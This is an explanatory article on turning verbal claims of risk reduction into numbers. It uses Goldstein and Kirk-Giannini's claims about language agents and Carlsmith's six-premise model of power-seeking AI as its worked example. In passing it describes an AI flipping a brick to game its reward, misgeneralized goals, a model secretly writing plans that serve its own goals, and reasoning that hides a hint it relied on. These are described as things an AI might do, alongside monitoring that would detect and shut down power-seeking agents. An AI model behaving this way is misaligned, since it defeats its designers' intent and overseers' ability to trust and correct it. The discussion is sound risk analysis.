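# Turning verbal claims of risk reduction into numbers: the order-of-magnitude and halving conventions

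## Background: credences, reductions and risk models built by multiplication

Someone says that a risk of 10% has fallen "very substantially", and the reader must decide whether the new risk is 5%, 1% or 0.1%. Writers on risk often describe a change in words because they find it hard to put a figure on it. Yet anyone who wants to compare two dangers, or to decide how much to spend on one of them, needs a figure in the end. One way to get it is a convention: the writer fixes a factor for each word and then does the arithmetic. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, tried two such conventions on the risk that people lose control of an advanced AI system. In one, "very substantially" means division by ten; in the other it means division by two. (Language agents are programs that call a language model repeatedly and store their goals,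 beliefs and plans as readable sentences.)

The arithmetic needs a few elementary ideas from probability theory, and a model of the catastrophe to apply them to.

### Credence and the chain rule

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. Somebody with a credence of 0.1 in rain tomorrow would think 10 pence a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. A forecaster can check 10% forecasts of rain by counting how many of the days with that forecast were wet. No such record exists for an event that can happen only once, such as human extinction. Frequentist statisticians reserve the word "probability" for long-run frequencies, so they refuse to assign one to a one-off event. Bayesians treat probability as a degree of belief and see no obstacle in principle to doing so. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*,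 an essay that estimates the chance of human ruin by AI, openly sides with the Bayesians, as does, in practice, anyone who puts a percentage on an unprecedented catastrophe. A "10% risk" of this kind is one person's credence, and someone else with the same evidence may hold a different one.

A conditional probability is the probability of one claim on the supposition that another is true. The chain rule uses conditional probabilities to find how probable it is that several claims are all true:

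P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose a commuter's train is late on 30 mornings out of a hundred. On 15 of those 30, the commuter misses the connecting bus, and on 6 of those 15 there is no taxi at the station either. This sequence makes the commuter late for work on 6 mornings in a hundred, and the chain rule gives the same answer: 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06.

The third number is higher than it would be on an ordinary morning, when the rank might be empty only one time in ten. Taxis are scarce when a whole trainload of people has missed the bus. Putting the ordinary 0.1 into the formula would give 1.5%, a quarter of the right answer. Each number in the chain has to be the probability of its claim given that all the earlier claims are true.

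Changing one probability changes the product by the same factor. If the railway halves the number of late trains and the two later probabilities stay the same, the product falls from 6% to 3%.

A conjunctive risk model applies the same calculation to a catastrophe. The modeller lists the premises that must all be true for the catastrophe to happen by a particular route, gives each a probability conditional on the ones before it, and multiplies the probabilities. The product covers only that route, just as the 6% leaves out the chance that the commuter is late because of oversleeping.

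### Relative and absolute reduction

"The risk fell by 10%" has two meanings. If the risk was 20%, a relative reduction of 10% removes a tenth of it, leaving 18%, while an absolute reduction of 10% removes ten percentage points, leaving 10%. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) writes the risk that remains from an initial risk r as (1 − f)r after a relative reduction of f, and as r − f after an absolute reduction of f. An absolute reduction of f is therefore a relative reduction of f/r, so the two agree only when the initial risk is 100% and differ more as the initial risk gets smaller.

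The difference between an absolute and a relative reduction can be very large. Thorstad's example is a claim by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who supposed that the future might hold 10<sup>16</sup> human lives and estimated that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million of them. The calculation is 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup>, and Thorstad points out that it works only for an absolute reduction. If 10<sup>−8</sup> is instead a relative reduction in a 1% risk, the expected gain is one million lives, a hundredth as many.

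Phrases like "very substantially" should describe relative reductions if they are to apply to risks of any size. For example, a 40% risk can be halved but cannot fall by fifty percentage points.

Every risk also applies to a period of time, and the size of a reduction can depend on which period is meant. Thorstad gives the formula for a risk that repeats. If the chance of catastrophe in each century is r, the chance of at least one catastrophe in N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>. At 20% a century, the risk over two centuries is 36%. Halving the risk in each century to 10% lowers the two-century risk to 19%, slightly more than half its original value. Over thousands of centuries, the same halving barely lowers the total risk, because catastrophe is still almost certain at 10% a century.

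### Factors, orders of magnitude and odds

The reduction factor is the old probability divided by the new one. A fall from 10% to 1% has a factor of 0.10 / 0.01 = 10. A relative cut of f has a factor of 1/(1 − f), so cuts of 25%, 50% and 90% have factors of about 1.33, 2 and 10. Percentages make large reductions look more alike than they are, since a 99% cut leaves one tenth as much risk as a 90% cut.

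An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so reducing 10% by one order gives 1%, and reducing it by two gives 0.1%. The three candidate readings of "very substantially" given at the start, 5%, 1% and 0.1%, are reductions from 10% by factors of 2, 10 and 100.

Some calculations use odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 10% corresponds to odds of 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9, or "1 to 9". Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

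Odds are convenient because evidence multiplies them by a single number, the Bayes factor. This is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If the evidence is half as probable when the claim is true as when it is false, the Bayes factor is 1/2. Odds of 1/9 then become 1/18, which is a probability of 1/19, or about 5.3%.

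Stating a Bayes factor requires at least a rough estimate of two conditional probabilities, but people sometimes use the term without having either. Robins did so in 2025. Robins multiplied the probabilities of a list of claims to get a 37.5% chance of doom, thought this too high, and used several "Bayes factors" to reduce it to 3.38%, a reduction factor of about eleven. One of these was for the much lower estimates of superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests). A year later Robins withdrew the method, and now holds that Bayes' theorem alone does not determine how far to move toward someone else's estimate. Robins instead takes a weighted average and admits that the weight is largely arbitrary.

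### Carlsmith's six premises

The conjunctive model behind Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's figures comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith asks whether AI systems that seek power against human wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. By this he means, loosely, an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to human civilisation.

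Carlsmith has in mind what he calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems, which have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They plan with a model of the world that is accurate enough for them to foresee what gaining and keeping power would do for them. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the premises above it, and the last column gives the running product.

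| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause great damage, over $1 trillion in all | 65% | 13.5% |
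| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%.

The six figures are supported in rather different ways. The 65% for the first premise is Carlsmith's forecast of AI progress. He does not defend it in the report and invites readers to substitute their own. He gives the second premise 80% because he expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary, or at least very useful, for much of the work people want AI to do. The remaining 20% mostly reflects the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems could do that work just as well.

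Carlsmith had the most trouble with the third premise. He thinks it would be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power. But the premise concerns only the circumstances a system would actually meet, and it also requires the dangerous version to look good enough to deploy. A system might look good enough by pretending to be safer than it is, though Carlsmith considers this a fairly specific behaviour and expects people to watch for it. He also expects ordinary testing to expose many faults, and decision-makers to have their own reasons to avoid systems they cannot vouch for. He therefore gives the premise a probability of 40%.

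If the third premise holds, people are probably building dangerous systems that somebody is tempted to use, and the fourth becomes more likely than not. Carlsmith weighs this against the chance that smaller accidents will have made the world more cautious first. The fifth premise is much stronger than the fourth. The trillion dollars of damage in the fourth is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but far short of the end of human control, and he thinks the world might still respond effectively at that point. The sixth is largely a value judgement, and Carlsmith says that he has not thought about it very much.

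Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wanted to estimate the risk if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, where AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at human level or above. They therefore dropped Carlsmith's first two premises and multiplied his probabilities for the last four: 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.0988, which they round to 10%. Strictly, Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise assumes strong incentives to build the systems as well as the ability to build them. Given the ability alone, his numbers yield 0.8 × 0.0988, or 7.9%. The difference disappears if we assume that nobody would build AGI without a strong incentive.

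Carlsmith treated the 5% as a rough estimate. The product ranged from about 1% with low values for every premise to about 40% with high values, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were most on his mind. He would also add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six premises.

The forecasting company Good Judgment put the same six premises to a group of superforecasters, and Carlsmith reports their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). Their median probabilities, in order, were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These are higher than Carlsmith's for the first three premises and much lower for the last three. The last four multiply to 0.29%, about a thirty-fourth of his 9.88%. All six multiply to about 0.2%, although the group's direct answer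 for the whole argument was 1%. Medians taken question by question don't necessarily multiply to the median answer to the combined question. The baseline, the probability from which the reduction starts, is therefore in dispute by more than an order of magnitude before anyone chooses a factor for "very substantially".

The figures in the table date from 2021, and Carlsmith has since raised the total. In a note added to the report in May 2022, he put the risk by 2070 above 10%. In March 2023 he also put the chance that he lives to see humanity permanently lose power to AI above 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, written in November 2025 as he moved to the AI company Anthropic, he gave a "double-digit" probability, with no date, that AI destroys humanity's entire future. The first premise is probably the most out of date, since Robins, writing in 2026, put the chance that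 AGI is not coming soon at only 5%. A calculation that takes AGI for granted is unaffected by that change but still depends on the later premises. None of Carlsmith's three later statements breaks the new total down among those premises, so anyone applying a reduction to his model premise by premise still has to start from the 2021 numbers.

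## The two conventions and the case they were written for

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from Carlsmith's 2021 numbers and ask how far the arrival of language agents should lower them. They consider what they call a misalignment catastrophe, an existential catastrophe that happens because humans lose control of an AGI. They exclude catastrophes that people cause on purpose with an AGI's help, so their percentages don't cover terrorism or war.

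The four premises they keep are easier to follow with names. The numbers are Carlsmith's.

- Difficulty (0.4): it is much harder to build AGI with an acceptably low probability of seeking power than to build AGI that performs similarly but lacks that safeguard.
- Power-seeking (0.65): some AGI systems will meet inputs that cause them to seek power.
- Disempowerment (0.4): this power-seeking will grow until humanity has permanently lost power.
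- Catastrophe (0.95): the loss of power will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's power-seeking premise requires over a trillion dollars of damage, while this wording only requires that some systems seek power. The weaker claim is more probable, so 0.65 is probably too low for it. Disempowerment is also less likely to follow from it, so 0.4 is probably too high for the next premise. The two discrepancies cancel in the product, because a permanent loss of human power would involve over a trillion dollars of damage anyway.

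### What a language agent changes

A language agent is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A program keeps files that record the agent's observations, goals and plans in ordinary sentences. It gives the relevant sentences to the model, prompts it for a plan and adds that plan to the files.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is a 2023 experiment by Park and colleagues, who put language agents into a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent began with a short biography. The program logged the agent's observations, and the language model scored them for importance, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for each day. One character started a day with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day canvassing. By the evening the whole town was talking about his chances.

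Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare language agents with systems trained by reinforcement learning, where a designer writes a mathematical reward and the system learns by trial and error to maximize it. The reward can easily fail to match what the designer wanted. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The system learned to turn the red brick upside down instead. Someone using a language agent would write "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect the language model to have enough common sense not to flip the brick.

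Even with a good reward, a system may learn the wrong goal. Another group trained a system to open chests with keys, in a setting with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to a setting with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. It had learned to treat a means as an end. This worries Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini because power is a useful means to almost any end, so a system that confuses the two might pursue power for its own sake. They think a language agent would be unlikely to make this mistake, since its designer can tell it in words what the keys are for.

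The last difference is that people can read a language agent's goals and plans. The language model inside the agent is still opaque, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini admit that their proposal may do little to explain what happens inside the model. They compare the model to a human brain. Nobody can read a person's intentions from their neurons, but we can still explain what people do by their beliefs and desires.

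### From features to words

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that language agents reduce the probability of the difficulty premise "very substantially". Designers can state goals in plain language and add constraints such as "Do not harm humans", which removes much of the difficulty of building a safe system.

They call the reduction in the power-seeking premise "moderate". This probability assumes that the difficulty premise is true, meaning that safe AGI has turned out to be hard to build despite language agents. Even then, they argue, fewer inputs would trigger power-seeking in a language agent than in other systems. They do not explain why this reduction is smaller than the other two, but it may be because the agents' main advantage has already partly failed if the difficulty premise is true.

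The grade for disempowerment is again "very substantial", this time because the agents' plans are readable. People could detect and shut down an agent that was planning to seek power, and AI systems less capable than an AGI could do some of the monitoring. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini leave the catastrophe premise unchanged. The way the responsible systems store their plans has little effect on how bad it would be for humanity to lose power permanently. All three reductions also include a judgement about how widely people will use language agents.

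The disempowerment grade is only as good as the record people would read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider whether an advanced language model, which they call "GPT-10", might develop its own goals and write plans that secretly serve them. They reply that nobody tells the model that its answers are driving an agent. They also argue that because its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed while the agent runs, the model could pursue a long-term plan only by writing it into the agent's memory, where people could find it.

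Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes gave reasoning that supported an answer hinted at in the question without mentioning the hint. They reply that a language agent's prompts would not contain such hints, and report that GPT-4 did not make the error when they tried to reproduce it.

A reader raised a harder problem in the comments on an earlier version, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had entered for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest. The reader pointed out that training with human feedback already rewards models for how they behave over fairly long tasks, and that developers would probably train models specifically to act as agents, which they now do routinely. Such training could teach a model to steer the agent, which brings back the danger of a wrongly learned goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini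 replied that this would be quite different from the systems they had in mind, and that they claimed only that there were safer ways to set up a language agent. That reply is a reasonable defence of the design, but it gives less support to the probabilities, which are supposed to describe AGI as people will actually build it.

Goldstein's later work is also less hopeful about detection. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) describe four ways humanity might survive advanced AI, one of which is that people reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy it. They see serious obstacles to this. More powerful systems need more reliable safeguards, there are limits to how reliable safeguards can get, and developers will be tempted to give up a little control for a large gain in power. Cappelen and colleagues put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5%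 or more. This figure is not directly comparable with the 2023 paper's results, because it includes deliberate misuse, covers a few thousand years and does not assume that AGI will arrive. But these obstacles count against the 2023 grade for disempowerment, which depends on detection being easy.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say they began with words because they "find it difficult to assign precise probabilities" when so many uncertain factors bear on the future. Carlsmith also warns that his premises are too imprecise for real forecasting and that readers should hold his numbers very lightly. He gives numbers anyway because he thinks they communicate his best guess better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make it easier for others to disagree with him productively. A critic can reply to "40%" with "I would say 10%", but has to find out what "very substantially" means before disputing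 it.

### The two mappings, line by line

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini first describe their reductions in words, then try two sets of numbers "for concreteness". In the first set, a "very substantial" reduction divides the risk by ten and a "moderate" one divides it by two. In the second, which they call "much more modest", a "very substantial" reduction cuts the risk by 50% and a "moderate" one cuts it by 25%.

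| Premise | Baseline | Grade | First mapping | Second mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.40 | very substantial | 0.40 ÷ 10 = 0.04 | 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 |
| Power-seeking | 0.65 | moderate | 0.65 ÷ 2 = 0.325 | 0.65 × 0.75 = 0.4875 |
| Disempowerment | 0.40 | very substantial | 0.40 ÷ 10 = 0.04 | 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 |
| Catastrophe | 0.95 | no change | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.0988 | | 0.000494 | 0.018525 |

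With the first mapping, the difficulty and power-seeking premises multiply to 0.04 × 0.325 = 0.013. Multiplying by 0.04 for disempowerment gives 0.00052, and then multiplying that by 0.95 for catastrophe gives 0.000494, or about 0.05%. The risk falls from roughly one in ten to one in two thousand, a reduction by a factor of 0.0988 / 0.000494 = 200, which is the product of the three separate factors, 10 × 2 × 10.

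The second mapping gives 0.2 × 0.4875 = 0.0975 for the first two premises, 0.0195 after adding disempowerment, and 0.018525 after adding catastrophe. (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini round 0.4875 to 0.49, which doesn't change their answer of 1.9%.) A 25% cut divides the risk by 4/3, so the total reduction is by a factor of 2 × 4/3 × 2 = 16/3, or about 5.3. The resulting risk is about one in 54, 37.5 times the result of the first mapping.

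Both calculations use the same words and grades, but their factors differ enough that the two scales overlap. Halving a probability is a "moderate" reduction in the first mapping and a "very substantial" one in the second. If Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had written only that language agents halve the probability of some premise, a reader could not have told which of their two words applied.

The mappings also differ in the relative sizes they assign to the words. Three moderate reductions in a row reduce risk by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 in the first mapping, less than one very substantial reduction, but by a factor of (4/3)<sup>3</sup>, about 2.4, in the second, more than one very substantial reduction. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give no reason for choosing ten over five, or 25% over 40%. They offer both sets of numbers as suppositions to show how their argument might work out.

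### The headline of one order of magnitude

Near the start of the paper, before either calculation, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the rise of language agents should lower rational credence in a misalignment catastrophe by "approximately one order of magnitude". That would take the 9.88% baseline to 0.988%, but neither mapping produces this figure. The first gives a reduction by a factor of 200, or 2.3 orders of magnitude, which leaves a twentieth as much risk as a tenfold reduction would. The second gives a factor of 5.3, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude, which rounds to one but leaves nearly twice as much risk as a tenfold reduction.

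We can work backwards to find the factors that would give the headline. Let *s* be the factor for "very substantial" and *m* the factor for "moderate". The grades contain two very substantial reductions and one moderate one, so a tenfold fall requires

*s* × *s* × *m* = 10, and therefore *s* = √(10/*m*).

If "moderate" means halving the risk, as in the first mapping, *s* is √5, or about 2.2. A "very substantial" reduction would then be a cut of 55%, only slightly more than the "moderate" cut of 50%. If "moderate" means a cut of 25%, as in the second mapping, *s* is √7.5, or about 2.7, and a "very substantial" reduction would be a cut of 63%.

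Keeping either mapping's value for "very substantial" gives worse results. If *s* = 10, *m* has to be 0.1, so a "moderate reduction" would multiply the probability by ten. If *s* = 2, *m* has to be 2.5, so a moderate reduction would be larger than a very substantial one.

More generally, suppose only that a "very substantial" reduction is bigger than a "moderate" one. For the headline to hold, *s* must then lie between the cube root of 10 (about 2.15) and the square root of 10 (about 3.16), so a "very substantial" reduction must be a cut of between 54% and 68%. For example, "very substantial" could mean a 60% cut and "moderate" a 37.5% cut, since these divide the risk by 2.5 and 1.6, and 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.6 = 10. Those are plausible meanings for the two terms, but they are much closer to the second mapping than to the first.

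Someone who thought the two mappings equally likely to be correct could also get roughly the right answer by averaging the two final risks, 0.0494% and 1.8525%. The average is 0.95%, a reduction factor of 10.4, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not present their headline figure as an average. Nearly all of the average comes from the second mapping, so replacing the first mapping's result with zero would only lower it to 0.93%.

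The simplest explanation may be that the headline is a separate judgement about the total, made without multiplying the parts. Such a judgement is legitimate, and comparing it with the product is a useful check. Here it shows that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini either expect a smaller total reduction than their first mapping implies or use "very substantially" to mean a reduction by less than a factor of ten.

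### The baseline, once more

Including Carlsmith's 80% for strong incentives lowers the baseline from 9.88% to 7.9%. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which takes Carlsmith's argument as a leading formulation, still lists being able to build the systems and having strong incentives to build them as separate premises.

An appendix to Carlsmith's report offers a check on this figure. There he restates the argument in three steps, without assuming strong incentives. He lowers the probability of the difficulty premise to 35%, reasoning that without such incentives a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy. He then gives 20% for everything after it. The product, given only that people can build the systems, is 0.35 × 0.20 = 7%.

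From a baseline of 7.9%, the first mapping gives about 0.04% and the second about 1.5%. The reduction factors are still 200 and 5.3, so correcting the baseline does not bring either mapping closer to the headline.

### Garfinkel's "order of magnitude"

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were not the first to describe a change in this risk as an order of magnitude. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview with Garfinkel, who was then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had re-examined the older arguments that advanced AI would escape human control, especially those in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and found them weaker than he once thought.

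Lempel asked Garfinkel how much less weight he gave to the AI risk argument than he had about a year and a half earlier. "Probably a lot less", Garfinkel said. He described the drop in how likely he thought existential safety failures were as "maybe" and "roughly" an order of magnitude, though he said he didn't really know how to put a number on it.

Garfinkel also translated words into a factor, and he was open about how loose the translation was. His order of magnitude applies to his overall credence. He did not derive it from reductions in separate premises, so it cannot conflict with a product of such reductions, as the 2023 headline does. In the interview, he gave no probability for before or after the drop. Answering questions about it afterwards, he put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.1% and 1%. A tenfold drop to that range would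 have started from between 1% and 10%.

The claimed cause of the fall also differs between the two uses. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that a new technology has made the world safer and that everyone's credence should fall as a result. Garfinkel was reporting that his own credence had fallen because he found gaps in an argument. He compared himself to a mathematician who finds an unjustified assumption in a published proof. The mathematician should trust the proof less, but shouldn't conclude that the theorem is false. Garfinkel still wanted a lot of resources to go into finding out whether the risk was real. He had meanwhile become more concerned about other long-term effects of AI, though not enough to offset the drop.

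His estimate was higher in Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance* (2023), where he put the risk of an existential catastrophe from unsafe AI this century somewhere in the low to middle single digits, in per cent. He said his method was not solid enough for the exact time period to matter much. He was unsure how to choose a starting probability for such an event, or which past events to compare it with, and he thought those choices could greatly change the answer.

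## What a reduction means on the scale of probability and on the scale of odds

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's two mappings divide probabilities by fixed numbers. But evidence multiplies odds, so the factor by which it lowers a probability depends on the starting probability. A tenfold cut in a 40% credence therefore takes stronger evidence than a tenfold cut in a 1% credence.

### The evidence behind a reduction

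The difficulty premise starts at a probability of 0.4, which is odds of 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. The first mapping lowers it to 0.04, which is odds of 0.04/0.96, or 1/24. This divides the odds by 16, which requires a Bayes factor of 16 against the premise.

In general, dividing a probability *p* by *k* takes a Bayes factor against the claim of

(*k* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

Dividing a probability *p* by *k* divides the odds by almost exactly *k* when *p* is tiny, but by much more than *k* when *p* is close to 1. For example, halving a credence of 99% divides the odds by 101.

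| Change in probability | Divided by | Bayes factor needed against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.04 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.65 to 0.325 | 2 | 3.9 |
| 0.40 to 0.20 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 0.001 to 0.0005 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 0.65 to 0.4875 | 1.33 | 1.95 |

Two people can therefore agree that a risk has fallen tenfold and disagree about how strong the evidence for that must be. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises put disempowerment at 5%, so a tenfold cut would require a Bayes factor of about 10.5 for them and 16 for Carlsmith.

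A factor of 16 is a strong claim about language agents. Someone who moves from 0.4 to 0.04 purely because these agents have appeared must think they were 16 times as likely to appear in a world where safe AGI is not much harder to build as in one where it is much harder. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents are easier to align and then lower the probability, without defending that ratio or any other.

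### The worked case with the factors applied to odds

If the words instead describe the strength of the evidence, "very substantial" means dividing the odds by ten in the first mapping, and "moderate" means dividing them by two. In the second mapping, "very substantial" means reducing the odds by 50%, and "moderate" means reducing them by 25%.

| Premise | Baseline | Baseline odds | First mapping | Second mapping |
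|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.40 | 2/3 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Power-seeking | 0.65 | 13/7 | 0.481 | 0.582 |
| Disempowerment | 0.40 | 2/3 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Catastrophe | 0.95 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.0988 | | 0.0018 | 0.035 |

The first mapping now gives about 0.18% instead of 0.05%, and the second about 3.5% instead of 1.9%. The total reduction factors drop from 200 to 55 and from 5.3 to 2.9, so the second result is 19 times the first instead of 37.5 times. The headline reduction of one order of magnitude still lies between the two factors.

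The change of scale matters this much because the premises have middling probabilities. It would hardly matter for the final risk, which is small. Dividing the odds of the overall 9.88% risk by 200 gives a probability of 0.055%, close to the 0.049% from dividing the probability itself. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) gives the general result that when several probabilities multiply to a small one, the logarithm of the product's odds is close to the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities. Its author is looking for a scale on which each step down in extinction risk would justify the same spending, and is not sure that log-odds is the right one.

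### Which scale suits which claim

A vaccine that prevents half of infections halves a person's risk, whether that risk was 2% or 60%. It lowers the risk by changing what happens, even if nobody learns anything new. Dividing the probability is therefore right for a safeguard that stops a fixed share of the cases that would otherwise end badly. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini lower the disempowerment premise for a reason of this kind, since they expect people to detect and disable agents that plan to seek power. If monitoring would stop nine in ten of the power-seeking episodes that would otherwise end in disempowerment, the probability falls from 0.4 to 0.04, and no evidence with a Bayes factor of 16 is needed.

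Odds suit new evidence about a claim that is already true or false. A test result, for example, can change a doctor's estimate of whether a patient is ill, but reading it doesn't change the patient's health. Odds also let people agree on the strength of evidence without agreeing on a starting probability. The superforecasters' median for the difficulty premise was 58%, and Carlsmith's estimate was 40%. If both accepted a Bayes factor of 10 against the premise, their probabilities would fall to 12% and 6%.

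A reduction in the difficulty premise could apply to either the probability or the odds. If language agents are an invention that makes safe AGI easy in nine of the ten cases where it would have been hard, the probability that it is hard falls tenfold. If their success is a sign that safe AGI was never going to be very hard, it is evidence, and the reduction should apply to the odds. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write in both ways, saying that language agents reduce the difficulty of alignment and that "updating" on the rise of these agents should lower rational credence.

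The reason given for the "moderate" cut in the power-seeking premise is that language agents would seek power on fewer possible inputs. Neither scale quite fits this reason, because it is a claim about a rate. Suppose AGI systems meet many inputs, each with the same small and independent chance of setting off power-seeking, and that together these give a 65% chance that it occurs at least once. Halving the number of dangerous inputs raises the chance that power-seeking never occurs from 0.35 to √0.35, or about 0.59. The premise's probability falls to 41%, compared with 32.5% when the probability is halved and 48% when the odds are halved.

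### Chances of failure and chances of success

Halving a 65% chance of failure to 32.5% nearly doubles the chance of success, from 35% to 67.5%. Writers may call the same change moderate or dramatic, depending on whether they look at the chance of failure or the chance of success.

When a risk is small, halving it adds little to the chance of safety. Cutting a risk from 2% to 1%, for example, raises the chance of safety only from 98% to 99%.

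In the worked case, measuring each cut by the chance that the premise is false even reverses the order of the two grades. The first mapping's "very substantial" cut in the difficulty premise, from 40% to 4%, raises that chance from 60% to 96%, a factor of 1.6. Its "moderate" cut in the power-seeking premise raises the corresponding chance by a factor of 1.93. The order also reverses in the second mapping, where the factors are 1.33 and 1.46.

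Carlsmith was aware that wording of this sort could sway him. In the appendix to his report he rewrote the six premises as ways for things to go well, with probabilities of 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%, each conditional on the earlier ones having failed. Only one has to come true, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is the sum of the overall chances of the six routes, about 95%, which agrees with his original 5% chance of catastrophe. He found the cross-check somewhat helpful but doubted that it did much against framing effects, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original premises. The first mapping can't be applied to this list, because a tenfold increase in 60% would exceed 100%.

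Odds avoid the problem because halving the odds of failure always doubles the odds of success. A factor chosen for one therefore works equally well for the other.

### Bans and decibans

Bayes factors multiply, so their logarithms add. Codebreakers in the Second World War measured these logarithms in bans, a unit that appears in Turing's *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a wartime paper published only after the British government declassified it. A ban is a factor of ten in the odds. A deciban is a tenth of a ban, or a factor of 10<sup>1/10</sup> (about 1.26).

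Turing explains the deciban with the example of a man who may have died of heart failure. He assumes that one man in five dies this way and that two-thirds of those men die in bed, compared with a quarter of other men, though he warns that his facts are "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate". Dying in bed therefore has a Bayes factor of (2/3)/(1/4), or 8/3, which is 4.3 decibans. It raises the odds of heart failure from 1/4 to 2/3 and the probability from 20% to 40%. If the man's father also died of heart failure (3.8 decibans) and his bedroom was on the ground floor (10 decibans), the evidence totals 18.1 decibans. The starting odds of 1/4 are about -6 decibans, so the sum is about 12 decibans, or odds of 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure.

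I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Turing on German ciphers, later called the same quantity the "weight of evidence". He thought a deciban was about the smallest change in it that people could notice intuitively.

A tenfold reduction in odds corresponds to 10 decibans of evidence, a halving to 3, and the second mapping's 25% cut to 1.2. (Forensic scientists also have scales that attach words to ranges of Bayes factors.) When the same words describe a reduction in probability, the number of decibans depends on the starting probability. Cutting 0.4 to 0.04 takes 12 decibans. Halving 0.65 takes 5.9, and halving 0.4 takes 4.3, exactly the weight of evidence that the man's death in bed provides in Turing's example.

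Decibans can be added for several pieces of evidence about one theory, but only if the pieces are independent of one another both when the theory is true and when it is false. Adding them across premises gives the wrong total when one development bears on several premises. In the first mapping, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply it, the reductions in the three premises need 12.0, 5.9 and 12.0 decibans, about 30 in all, but the fall in the whole risk from 9.88% to 0.0494% is worth only 23.5. The totals differ because the odds for each premise cover only worlds in which the earlier premises hold, while the odds for the whole risk are those of catastrophe against every world that escapes it.

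Decibans also make it easy to compare the reduction with the dispute about the baseline. The headline reduction, from 9.88% to 0.988%, is 10.4 decibans. The gap between Carlsmith's 9.88% and the 0.29% implied by the superforecasters' medians is 15.8 decibans.

Turing could use a rough baseline because his evidence was so strong. In one example, three messages in a new cipher all have the same two letters in the 17th and 18th places, and he asks whether this is a rule. He multiplies three guesses to get a starting probability of 1/500 × 1/15 × 1/676, or about one in five million, and remarks that the reasoning is so vague that people usually just state the final figure. But the chance of three such matches by accident is 1/676<sup>3</sup>, about one in 300 million, so he ends with odds of 60 to 1 in favour of the rule. If his starting figure were ten times too high, the odds would still be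 6 to 1. He adds that the argument is "to some extent fallacious", since it covers only two explanations and there could be others that nobody has thought of.

### The baseline must leave the evidence out

An update is valid only if the baseline does not already include the evidence. Suppose someone hears about language agents, lowers a credence from 0.4 to 0.2, then reads the 2023 paper and divides by ten. They arrive at 0.02 by counting the same development twice. This error usually comes from taking the baseline from a recent survey or essay whose respondents or author already knew about language agents.

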